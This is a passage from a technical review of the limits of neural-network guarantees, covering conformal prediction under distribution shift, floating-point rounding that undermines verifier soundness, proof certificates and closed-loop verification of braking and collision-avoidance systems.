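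The guarantee has limits even when the cases are exchangeable. With 99 cases and a target of 99.5 per cent, the method would need the 100th smallest of 99 errors. No such error exists, so the interval has to be infinite. The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, and a particular engineer may have an unlucky set. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which applies the method to decide when an optimisation program can stop, includes a bound for this. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of n calibration cases, the coverage (the probability that the prediction contains the truth) is at least

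1 − α − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For a target of 90 per cent, 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence, this is 85.7 per cent.

### Why the guarantee cannot hold for each patient

Barber and colleagues use the example of a doctor who gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the intervals have 95 per cent coverage, they are right for 95 per cent of patients on average. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if such patients are rare enough and the intervals are right more often for everyone else. A 22-year-old patient would reasonably prefer a guarantee that accounts for their own age and symptoms.

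No useful method can guarantee 95 per cent coverage for every patient without assumptions about the distribution. When patients' measurements vary continuously, so that no two patients are exactly alike, any method that reaches 95 per cent coverage for each set of measurements, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length for almost every set. Barber and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

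This is because the method has to work for every distribution. For any measurements x and any outcome y, that includes a distribution in which one patient in a billion has exactly the measurements x and all such patients have the outcome y. Under this distribution, the interval for x must contain y with a probability of at least 95 per cent. But a few thousand past patients would almost certainly include none of these rare ones, so their data would look the same as if no such patients existed. The method cannot tell the two cases apart, so it has to include y in both. The same argument applies to every y, so, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states, every conceivable outcome must lie in the interval with a probability of at least 1 − α. A method can meet this requirement without being useful to a doctor, by returning all numbers 95 per cent of the time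 and none the rest of the time.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, 95 per cent coverage within every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of patients. Intervals with 99.5 per cent coverage overall would achieve this, because even if all the failures fell on one such group, they would affect at most 5 per cent of it. These intervals are very wide, but Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can meet the requirement with substantially narrower ones. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome for a given patient.

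The demand can be met if somebody names the groups in advance. A clinic can calibrate separately on patients under 25, and 19 past cases are enough to get a finite interval at 95 per cent. This gives a guarantee for that group as a whole, but still not for a 22-year-old with a rare disease. The theorem also doesn't apply if the clinic assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes, but somebody has to justify that medical assumption.

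### When the distribution shifts

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions, and "the system fails on the next input" is an event. So if the failure rate is at most p under the distribution used for testing, and the distribution in operation is within a distance d of it, the failure rate in operation is at most

p + d.

A distance of 0.01 therefore raises a bound of 0.1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, which is eleven times as high. The actual failure rate can come very close to this bound if 1 per cent of the inputs in operation are of a new type on which the system always fails. More testing under the old distribution hardly helps, because even three million tests without a failure leave a bound just above 1 per cent.

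Knowing more about the shift can often give a tighter bound. In the earlier example of a German speech recogniser, men made up 80 per cent of the speakers instead of the planned half. If the speakers within each group are otherwise as expected, the total variation distance is 0.3, which raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.1 per cent to a nearly useless 30.1 per cent. But no input is more than 1.6 times as likely as planned, so the failure rate is at most 1.6 times the original bound, or 0.16 per cent.

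In conformal prediction, the size of the shift can also simply be added to the error probability. In *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, a shift of at most ρ between the calibration cases and the new case lowers the guaranteed coverage from 1 − α to 1 − α − ρ. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that the measured coverage of a language model stayed above such a bound, although any such check depends on an estimate of the shift's size.

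Often the calibration cases themselves come from different distributions, because conditions changed while somebody was collecting them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, handle this by giving each past case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The errors then count towards the threshold in proportion to their weights. If the cases are independent, the coverage is at least

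1 − α − 2 · (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of case i and that of the new case. With all weights equal to 1, this describes ordinary conformal prediction. If every dᵢ is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02. This is twice the loss from the simple addition, which applies only when all the calibration cases have the same distribution.

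The weights are useful when conditions drift. Suppose the distance to the new case grows by 0.0001 with each step into the past. With 1,000 past cases of equal weight, the bound on the loss is 10 percentage points. If each case counts 1 per cent less than the one after it, the bound falls to 2 points. The weighting also reduces the effective sample, to about 100 cases here, and often widens the intervals. An abrupt change is harder to handle. With the same weights, if the distribution changed completely 100 steps ago, the loss can still be up to 37 points. The bound falls below 5 points after about 300 steps.

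Barber and colleagues tested the method on electricity data from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999. The model predicted the electricity transferred between the states at 3,444 points in time, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Ordinary conformal prediction reached 85.2 per cent, and did worst in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier. Weighting the errors raised the coverage to 89.0 per cent, and weighting the training data as well raised it to 89.3 per cent. Shuffling the data makes them exchangeable, and all three versions then came within a percentage point of the target.

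### Correcting for a shift

An older reweighting method aims to remove the loss of coverage entirely. It weights each calibration case by the ratio of its input's probability in operation to its probability during calibration. If men are 1.6 times as frequent in operation as during calibration, and women 0.4 times as frequent, each man gets a weight of 1.6 and each woman a weight of 0.4.

Barber and colleagues explain that this restores the full guarantee if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same and someone knows the ratio or a good approximation of it. The first condition might hold for a tank that is exposed to cold weather more often than before, but it would fail if a thermometer had aged, because the same reading would then correspond to a different temperature. The second fails for an input that never occurred during calibration, because no weight on the old cases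 can make up for a missing one. Barber and colleagues' own weights need neither condition, but they only limit how much the guarantee weakens.

Another option is to keep coverage at its target and accept wider predictions. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a shift by two numbers, ε and ρ. Every error may change by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of the cases may change arbitrarily. Total variation distance is the special case in which ε is zero. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this description to plan safe movements in a changing environment, and raises the error threshold to allow for the shift. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, ordinary conformal prediction would use the 901st smallest error as the threshold. If ρ is 0.05, the planner takes about the 952nd and adds ε.

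If ρ is at least as large as the permitted failure rate, even the largest calibration error is too small to serve as the threshold, and the interval becomes infinite. The formal guarantee still holds, but the prediction contains no information. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which compares several such descriptions of shift, states when the threshold is finite.

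### Why the distance is hard to estimate

All of these corrections require some knowledge of the shift. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, call it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without the probability densities of the two distributions. Comparing samples directly does not work. If the inputs are photographs, no photograph seen in operation will be identical to one in the calibration set, so the two samples have a total variation distance of 1 even if they come from the same distribution.

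Comparing the errors is easier than comparing the inputs, because each error is a single number and only the errors affect the coverage. But calculating the errors in operation requires the right answers, and someone who has 3,000 labelled cases from operation could test the system again instead of using the distance. Rare changes are also easy to miss. If 1 per cent of the inputs are of a new type, it takes about 300 inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A sample from this year also cannot rule out a change next year.

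Several recent methods therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a sensor reports two decimal places and all its readings rise by 0.001. The old and new readings share no values, so their total variation distance is 1, but their Wasserstein distance is only 0.001. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage on the assumption that the error has a bounded Lipschitz constant, so that a small change in the inputs can cause only a small change in the error. An architecture with a known Lipschitz constant could help justify this assumption.

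Correia and Louizos use unlabelled images from operation to bound the average loss of coverage over all possible targets, then weight the calibration cases to make that bound small. They tested this on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and noise, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The test used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled corrupted ones, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. The table gives the coverage, with the average number of labels per prediction in brackets.

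| Calibration | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.7% (2.7) | 58.7% (3.3) | 29.8% (3.3) |
| Estimated probability ratios | 84.0% (5.3) | 71.7% (12.7) | 48.2% (29.4) |
| Weights from the new bound | 94.8% (29.4) | 93.5% (123.3) | 84.0% (265.5) |
| Labelled corrupted images | 89.8% (10.7) | 89.9% (80.1) | 89.7% (338.6) |

The uncorrected method failed badly, and the size of its predictions did not reveal the failure, since they contained about three labels at every severity. The new weights helped a great deal in these experiments, but that improvement is not guaranteed. A bound on the average over all targets does not guarantee the result at the 90 per cent target, and this version of the method relies on an ordering of the errors that usually held in the experiments but that Correia and Louizos cannot guarantee. The last row shows that, for severely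 corrupted images, a prediction has to list about 339 of the 1,000 labels to reach 90 per cent coverage, even when labelled examples of the corruption are available.

Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, train the model itself to reduce a Wasserstein bound. On six datasets, they reduced the gap between target and actual coverage to 3.2 per cent. Their prediction sets were on average 37 per cent smaller than those of a worst-case method.

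### When someone chooses the inputs

A system with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent still fails on some inputs, and an attacker who finds one can submit it repeatedly and make the system fail every time. The total variation distance d between the attacker's inputs and the test distribution can be almost 1. The bound p + d is then about 1, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound rules out almost nothing. The inputs are also not exchangeable, because the attacker chooses each one after seeing the results of earlier ones.

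If the attacker's control is limited, the guarantee weakens by a known amount instead of lapsing. If an attacker controls at most 2 per cent of the inputs and the rest follow the tested distribution, the failure rate is at most 2.1 per cent. If the attacker can only make small changes to an image, randomised smoothing provides a bound for each image, whichever one the attacker picks. This bound holds because the developer adds the noise, and an attacker who controls the image cannot influence the noise.

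One statistical guarantee holds even for inputs that an attacker chooses freely. Barber and colleagues mention a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that adjusts the permitted failure rate after every prediction. Suppose the rate starts at 10 per cent, rises by 0.1 percentage points whenever the prediction interval contains the true value, and falls by 0.9 points whenever it misses. If the rate drops to zero or below, the method returns an infinite interval, which cannot miss. If it reaches 100 per cent, the method returns an empty interval, which always misses. The rate therefore stays roughly between 0 and 100 per cent, so its rises and falls must nearly cancel out. Over 10,000 predictions, between 910 and 1,010 must be misses, whatever the inputs are.

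The engineer has to learn the true temperature after each prediction, and during an attack the method may satisfy the bound by predicting a range that includes every possible temperature. The bound also covers only the total number of misses, so an attacker can still cause them when a wrong temperature does the most damage.

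## Differences between the verified model and the deployed program

A proof about a trained model applies to a product only if the product runs the same function that the proof describes. Strictly speaking, it almost never does, because most proofs use real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, while a computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation.

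Double precision, the usual 64-bit floating-point format, stores about 16 decimal digits. Near 10¹⁶, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶, and (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0. Reordering the same sum as (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives the exact answer, 1. Because of this rounding, the result can depend on the order of operations. A neuron may add thousands of terms, and different programs add them in different orders.

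Some properties still hold after rounding, because rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger one. For example, the network f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is still at most 1 on the unit square. Both differences are at most 1, and the computer can store 1 exactly, so the rounded differences are also at most 1. At least one of the two neurons outputs 0, so their sum is at most 1 too. Similarly, a ReLU network without negative weights stays monotone if the program always adds the terms in the same order.

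Monotonicity can also fail in the deployed program. In exact arithmetic, the activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. In 32-bit arithmetic, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but 0.93749994 for an x about 0.000003 higher. The proof that an architecture is monotone requires an activation that never decreases, so it doesn't cover a program that computes SoftSign in 32-bit arithmetic.

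Differences between the verified model and the deployed program mainly affect proofs that start from the model's weights. Guarantees from test runs and conformal prediction largely avoid the problem, because testers can sample the deployed program itself, including its rounding.

### False verdicts on real computers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) gave the first clear demonstration that a network declared robust could fail to be robust on real hardware. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier. For each dataset, they took 32 images that the verifier had declared robust and adjusted the brightness of each until the proof only just succeeded. They then searched the neighbourhood that the verifier had declared safe for an image that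 the running program labelled differently.

They did this for five standard implementations of the network, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors (GPUs). Of the 320 combinations of image and implementation, 82 produced a counterexample. All five implementations failed on both datasets. One that uses the Winograd algorithm, which saves time but rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82.

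Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a safety margin, for example by proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, does not guarantee robustness, because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the margin, and some networks amplify rounding errors far more than others. They also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the adjusted ones, so it produced no false proofs on them. They could still make CROWN fail by choosing the network's weights themselves.

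### One trained model, many programs

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that more careful arithmetic inside the verifier cannot solve the problem. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

The deployed program is a different mathematical object from the trained model. It accepts only inputs that the computer can represent, and it may have to round the weights. If it splits the work among parallel processors, the order of additions can vary from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs, which means the program isn't a function in the mathematical sense.

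A theoretically sound verifier can miss the deployed program's result if the two add numbers in different orders. Many verifiers calculate with intervals and round each end outwards. If the verifier calculates (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, every step is exact and its interval contains only 1. A deployed program that adds the 1 first gets 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2 and contained both results. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist for interval bounds and for the more refined methods built on them. Sorting the terms by size doesn't always give the most extreme result, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

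Researchers have built image classifiers whose behaviour depends on the precision of the computer's arithmetic or the order in which it adds numbers. One of them labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when a GPU processed ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when the same GPU processed them one at a time. No input triggers the change, so inspecting the images would not reveal it.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, on these networks in ten configurations. β-CROWN's method is part of the competition winner α,β-CROWN. Of the three networks that react to the order of additions, every configuration detected the easiest, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. None detected the network that reacts to precision either. The hardest network never misbehaved in the eight environments they tried, so the failure to detect it concerns orders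 of addition that are possible but that nobody observed. For precision, the networks did misbehave when run at the other precision.

They conclude that a practically sound verifier has to make strong assumptions about the environment. If the program always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can be practically sound by following them exactly, with the same precision and rounding. They don't provide such a verifier.

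### Bounding the rounding error

The order matters less if one can bound the error for all orders at once. If u is the largest relative error of a single operation, the rounding error in a sum of n products is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1, or roughly n · u,

times the sum of the products' absolute values (apart from a tiny term for numbers near zero). This classical bound holds in whatever order the program adds the terms. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, n · u is about 0.00018 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic it is 1.5, so the possible error is larger than the terms themselves.

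Murray uses this bound to correct the robustness certificates that follow from a Lipschitz constant. A larger constant would not help, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The program is therefore not Lipschitz, even if the architecture guarantees a constant for the trained model. Murray keeps the constant from real arithmetic and subtracts the rounding error separately. The certificate requires

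m − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

for every competing label. Here m is the computed lead of the chosen label over the competitor, L bounds how fast that lead can change in real arithmetic, and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other image within the radius. Both terms are necessary because the proof goes from the program to real arithmetic at one image and back to the program at another.

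Murray calculates E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives and adds some of its own. The method also checks at every layer that no number can grow too large for the format, because the error bound would not apply if one did.

The correction lowers certified accuracy. The last column of the table shows the result when the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and uses the measurements to tighten the bounds.

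| Task, in 32-bit arithmetic | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Bound tightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

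Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the inputs, which are much larger in relation to the certified radius. The size of the network doesn't explain the loss, because the network for 62 classes of characters has the same architecture and loses less than a percentage point. The correction causes no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies no inputs.

This weakens the guarantee by a known amount, which takes only milliseconds per input to calculate. The calculation again requires more than a verdict of "robust".

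The theorem assumes a known number format, standard rounding and layers that calculate their sums directly. Murray changes the constants to cover processors that replace very small numbers with zero, but leaves chip-specific routines and operations that merge several steps to future work. The Winograd algorithm calculates different intermediate numbers rather than adding the same products in another order, so it would need its own error bound. If a software update introduces a routine like this that nobody has analysed, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the outputs hardly change.

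### Verifying the code

One could instead verify the deployed program itself. Existing tools can do this for ordinary C code, modelling the computer's arithmetic bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight of them on 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct answers were known in advance, and each tool had 15 minutes of computing time per program.

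On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one for 3 per cent and none for the rest. CBMC gave the most verdicts, 371 correct and 121 wrong. Its errors were all false alarms, whereas PeSCo wrongly declared 10 programs safe. Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC gave the most correct verdicts, with 162.

Size was the main obstacle. The average tool solved 42 per cent of the problems about individual layers, but only 3 per cent for one group of networks from the neural network competition and none for another, although these networks have only a few hundred neurons. Mathematical functions such as the exponential also caused trouble, because the C language leaves their exact rounding to each library's authors.

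The 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 of the 912 problems but gave 10 wrong verdicts. The 2026 version solved 114 and gave no wrong verdicts. An error in the 2022 and 2023 versions produced up to 295 wrong verdicts, and the developers noticed it only when an earlier edition of this benchmark appeared.

Verifying the code would remove the gap between the model and the program more completely than a rounding bound does, but for now it works only for very small networks. The result also holds only for the C program that the tool examined, so it doesn't apply if the product runs the same weights through a GPU library.

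### Fixed orders and whole numbers

Developers can also make the deployed program easier to reason about by requiring it to add terms in a fixed order, so that the same input always gives the same output. *TAO* (2025) notes that libraries for this exist but reduce speed and require engineering effort. The program still rounds its results, but a verifier can now follow its operations one by one.

Quantisation replaces the network's numbers with coarser ones, often 8-bit integers. Integer addition is exact unless the result is too large to store, so the order of the additions no longer affects the result. Jia and Rinard describe a related way to remove rounding errors from existing programs. If every weight is a multiple of 0.01 and every input to a layer is a multiple of 0.1, each exact sum is a multiple of 0.001. Rounding the program's result to the nearest multiple of 0.001 then gives the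 exact sum, provided the program's error is below 0.0005.

A quantised network has different weights, so a verdict on the original doesn't cover it. Verifying the quantised network directly takes fundamentally different methods from those of mainstream verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The developer can instead bound the difference between the original and quantised networks, as after retraining. With quantisation, the developer knows in advance how far each weight can move, because the spacing of the coarser numbers sets the limit.

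### Proofs that a small program can check

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold but that nobody has proven correct. The verifier is one of its largest parts. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because such a verifier is a complex library for several platforms. Instead, the verifier can produce a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

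The network f has a certificate short enough to check by hand. Suppose somebody claims that f reaches 1.01 at a point of the unit square with x₁ ≥ x₂. At such a point f equals x₁ − x₂, so the following three inequalities would have to hold:

- x₁ ≤ 1
- −x₂ ≤ 0
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.01

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.01, which is false, so no such point exists. The same argument works for any number above 1 in place of 1.01, and swapping x₁ and x₂ proves the result for the other half of the square. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, to be applied before adding them. The checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand side is below zero. If the verifier has split the problem into cases, a checker must also confirm that they cover every possibility.

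Finding the right multipliers may take a large program many hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing them as fractions so the checker works without rounding and nobody has to trust the program that found them.

The verifier Marabou produces certificates for several activation functions, but its original C++ checker itself used rounded arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a slower replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Its developers proved its core sound in Imandra, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The next step would be to use such certificates in proofs about whole systems, which *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your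 Choice* (2026) still lists as future work.

A certificate removes the verifier from the trusted base, but the model can still differ from the program. The three inequalities above are about real numbers, so checking them exactly proves nothing about a program that rounds. Murray found false certificates from a certifier that calculates without rounding, which Tobler and colleagues had formally verified. Their proof is correct, but it assumes that the network also runs in real arithmetic. Murray's own theory has a machine-checked proof, but the 2,000 lines of Python that apply it do not, so they remain in the trusted base.

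### Files, compilers and hardware

Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between programs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes the conversion to ONNX as largely manual and unverified. The format also doesn't fix the order of operations. Software that runs the file may merge layers, and some machine-learning compilers choose between algorithms according to the current workload. The same file can therefore result in different programs running on two computers, or on one computer at different times.

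For a network written in C, a compiler that has been proven correct, such as CompCert, would remove compilation from the trusted base. For the other steps, the developer can at least record the exact versions and settings used for the proof and treat any change to them as creating a new program.

Unlike rounding errors, the errors caused by hardware faults have no useful size limit. The 32-bit format stores a weight of 1 as 32 binary digits. A fault that flips the last digit changes the weight by about one ten-millionth, but one that flips the second digit makes the weight infinite. The rounding theorems don't cover either case, since they assume that every operation returns the correctly rounded result. The guarantee no longer holds unless something detects or corrects the fault. Memory that corrects errors and a second computer that repeats the calculation make an undetected fault less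 likely, but the overall guarantee holds only with a probability that depends on the hardware.

### Do the errors matter without an attacker?

One could object that these counterexamples are artificial, since Jia and Rinard moved their images to the edge of what the verifier could prove, and Szász and colleagues designed their networks to deceive. Murray's experiments partly support this objection. For three normally trained image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, he found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, while the radii of practical interest were between 0.141 and 0.3. At those larger radii, his search found no counterexample to any test image's certificate.

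He then changed the weights so that the networks kept almost the same accuracy but had much larger rounding errors. The search now refuted the certificates of 24 test images for the first network, 204 for the second and 370 for the third. The original certifier could not distinguish these networks from the normal ones, because they are nearly the same in real arithmetic. So even where its certificates were harmless in practice, this was because the rounding errors happened to be small, which the certifier never checked.

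How much rounding matters depends on where the weights come from. If a company trains its own network, runs it in 32-bit arithmetic and has proven a property by a wide margin, rounding is unlikely to make the property fail. This judgement is based on experiments, so the company should not describe it as a proof. The judgement no longer applies if the company downloads the network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to show that it is safe, because the stranger may have chosen the weights to fool that verifier.

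Numerical errors can also do harm without an attacker. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* cites the loss of a 370 million dollar rocket to errors in converting numbers from one type to another. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates for normally trained networks at radii of up to 0.009, which is much closer to the radii that matter.

The stricter view is therefore right that an unsound proof is no proof, although this gives little indication of how often its verdict will be wrong. There is little reason to omit a rounding bound where one is available, since the loss from using the tightened bound was about one percentage point or less on five of Murray's six tasks. Developers mostly lack such a bound for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic or use unanalysed GPU routines. For example, the certificates for LipNeXt, which has two billion parameters,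 assume real arithmetic, so they apply only to the trained model as a mathematical object until someone bounds the error of the program that runs it.

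## Assumptions about the environment and the sensors

If a neural network controls a car's brakes, a proof about its outputs covers the braking command. Whether the car stops in time also depends on the brakes, the road and the accuracy of the sensors, so the car can still hit a wall even if the network computes exactly the right function.

In most machines that a network controls, each output also affects the next input. A steering command turns the car, the turn changes the camera's view, and the new picture leads to the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write one trip around the loop as four equations:

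- Sensing: o = g(s, e)
- Perception: ŝ = h(o)
- Control: u = π(ŝ)
- Dynamics: s′ = f(s, u)

The state s contains the facts that determine what happens next, such as the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. The sensor model g turns the state and the surrounding conditions e, such as the lighting, into an observation o. Perception estimates the state from the observation, and the controller chooses an action u. The dynamics model f then gives the next state s′. A verifier can read the perception and control software, but somebody has to supply f and g as assumptions because they describe the physical world.

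The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu shows how large the gap can be between a property of a neural network and the behaviour of the whole system. One standard property requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. It covers a single run of the network, but the system chooses a new advisory every second and may cancel the turn. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analyses the whole loop for an early version of the networks. It makes the task as easy as possible by assuming perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

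They started from all states in which the two aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, then worked backwards one second at a time, looking for a path that began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before feeding them to the networks. When this simplified system failed, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions in the original system too. The simplified system was safe only under stricter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed. Verifiers can now solve all the usual ACAS Xu problems, but those results don't rule out such collisions.

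### A car that has to stop

A simple braking calculation shows what each assumption contributes. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 m/s every second. It takes 4 seconds to stop and averages 10 m/s while braking, so it needs 40 m. In general, the stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is the initial speed and a is the deceleration.

The brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the distance estimate that triggers them, and the car covers another 10 m in that time. The estimate can be wrong by up to 2 m. The car must therefore brake when the estimated distance falls to 40 + 10 + 2 = 52 m. The true distance is then between 50 and 54 m, and the car stops between 0 and 4 m from the obstacle.

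The table shows what happens when only one assumption changes. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car can hit the obstacle if nobody adjusts the threshold.

| Change | Threshold needed | Impact speed with the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distance estimate wrong by up to 5 m | 55 m | 5.5 m/s |
| Delay of 0.7 s | 56 m | 6.3 m/s |
| Speed of 21 m/s | 56.6 m | 6.8 m/s |
| Deceleration of 2.5 m/s² | 92 m | 14.1 m/s |

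Every extra metre of sensor error raises the required threshold by exactly one metre, so an engineer who knows the new error can restore the guarantee by raising the threshold by the same amount.

If the braking power is halved, the stopping distance doubles to 80 m. The original proof assumed a deceleration of 5 m/s², so its guarantee no longer applies to this car. The formula gives a new threshold of 92 m, but a driver can use it only by knowing about the weak brakes in advance. Drivers usually discover ice by braking on it, when they have less than 80 m left to stop. The stopping distance also grows without limit as the deceleration approaches zero, so no threshold is safe unless somebody can guarantee a minimum deceleration.

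The guarantee also depends on where the car starts. If a child steps into the road 30 m ahead, the car cannot stop in time, whatever the threshold.

### Reachable sets and barrier certificates

The reachable set contains every state that a system can enter from its permitted starting states under any conditions the model allows. If this set contains no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe. In the braking example, the reachable states with zero speed lie between 0 and 4 m from the obstacle.

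For a system with a neural network, a verifier usually computes a set slightly larger than the true set of reachable states, one time step at a time. It bounds the network's outputs over all the current states, then uses the dynamics model to bound the next states. Each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, so the errors accumulate. After enough steps, the computed set may include a collision that the real system could never have. A verifier can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran did, but errors still accumulate if the steps are inexact.

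A barrier certificate avoids following the system through time. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state x and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

The system starts with B at or below zero, and B cannot rise, so B never becomes positive. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never enters one. *Verification of Quantum Systems using Barrier Certificates* (2023) gives this argument. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) uses a different third condition, under which B may rise in some places but must be strictly falling wherever it equals zero. For systems that move in discrete steps, it is enough that no step increases B. *A Physics-Informed Scenario Approach with Data Mitigation for Safety Verification* (2024) credits the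 discrete-time theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie in 2004.

For the car, once its brakes have taken effect, a suitable function is the stopping distance minus the distance d that remains:

B(d, v) = v²/(2 · 5) − d

The starting states are those in which the car has enough room to stop, so B is at most 0. In the unsafe states the car has passed the obstacle, so d is negative and B is positive. While the car brakes at 5 m/s², the stopping distance and the remaining distance both shrink at rate v, so B stays constant. For example, at 20 m/s with 41 m left, B = 40 − 41 = −1. One second later the car is travelling at 15 m/s with 23.5 m left, and B is still 22.5 − 23.5 = −1, so the car stops 1 m before the obstacle.

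If the brakes are stronger than assumed, B falls, so the same certificate covers every deceleration of at least 5 m/s². At 2.5 m/s², the stopping distance in the formula shrinks only half as fast as the remaining distance, so B rises and the certificate is no longer valid. *Construction of Parametric Barrier Functions for Dynamical Systems using Interval Analysis* (2015) accounts for such variation in the definition itself, by requiring the third condition to hold for every disturbance in a stated set.

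The car can still stop in time. With 100 m left, even the weaker brakes are enough, and replacing the 5 in the formula with 2.5 gives a certificate that proves it. A barrier certificate is sufficient to prove safety, but failure to find one does not show that a system is unsafe (*Barrier Certificates Revisited*, 2013).

A barrier certificate can prove safety for unlimited time, but it does not guarantee that the real system is safe if the dynamics model is wrong, because the third condition depends on how the system moves.

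### Replacing the camera with a model

So far the camera has been treated as a distance measurement with an error of up to 2 m. To verify the perception network together with the rest of the loop, a verifier needs the function g, which turns a distance and a set of conditions into an image, but nobody has a formula for g. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with another neural network, which generates an image from the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. A verifier can then bound this network's outputs as it would any other network's.

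They tested their procedure on an emergency braking benchmark. One network estimates the distance from 32-by-32-pixel images, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to reach a result for each one.

| Pictures | Proven safe | Unsafe run found | Undecided | GPU time |
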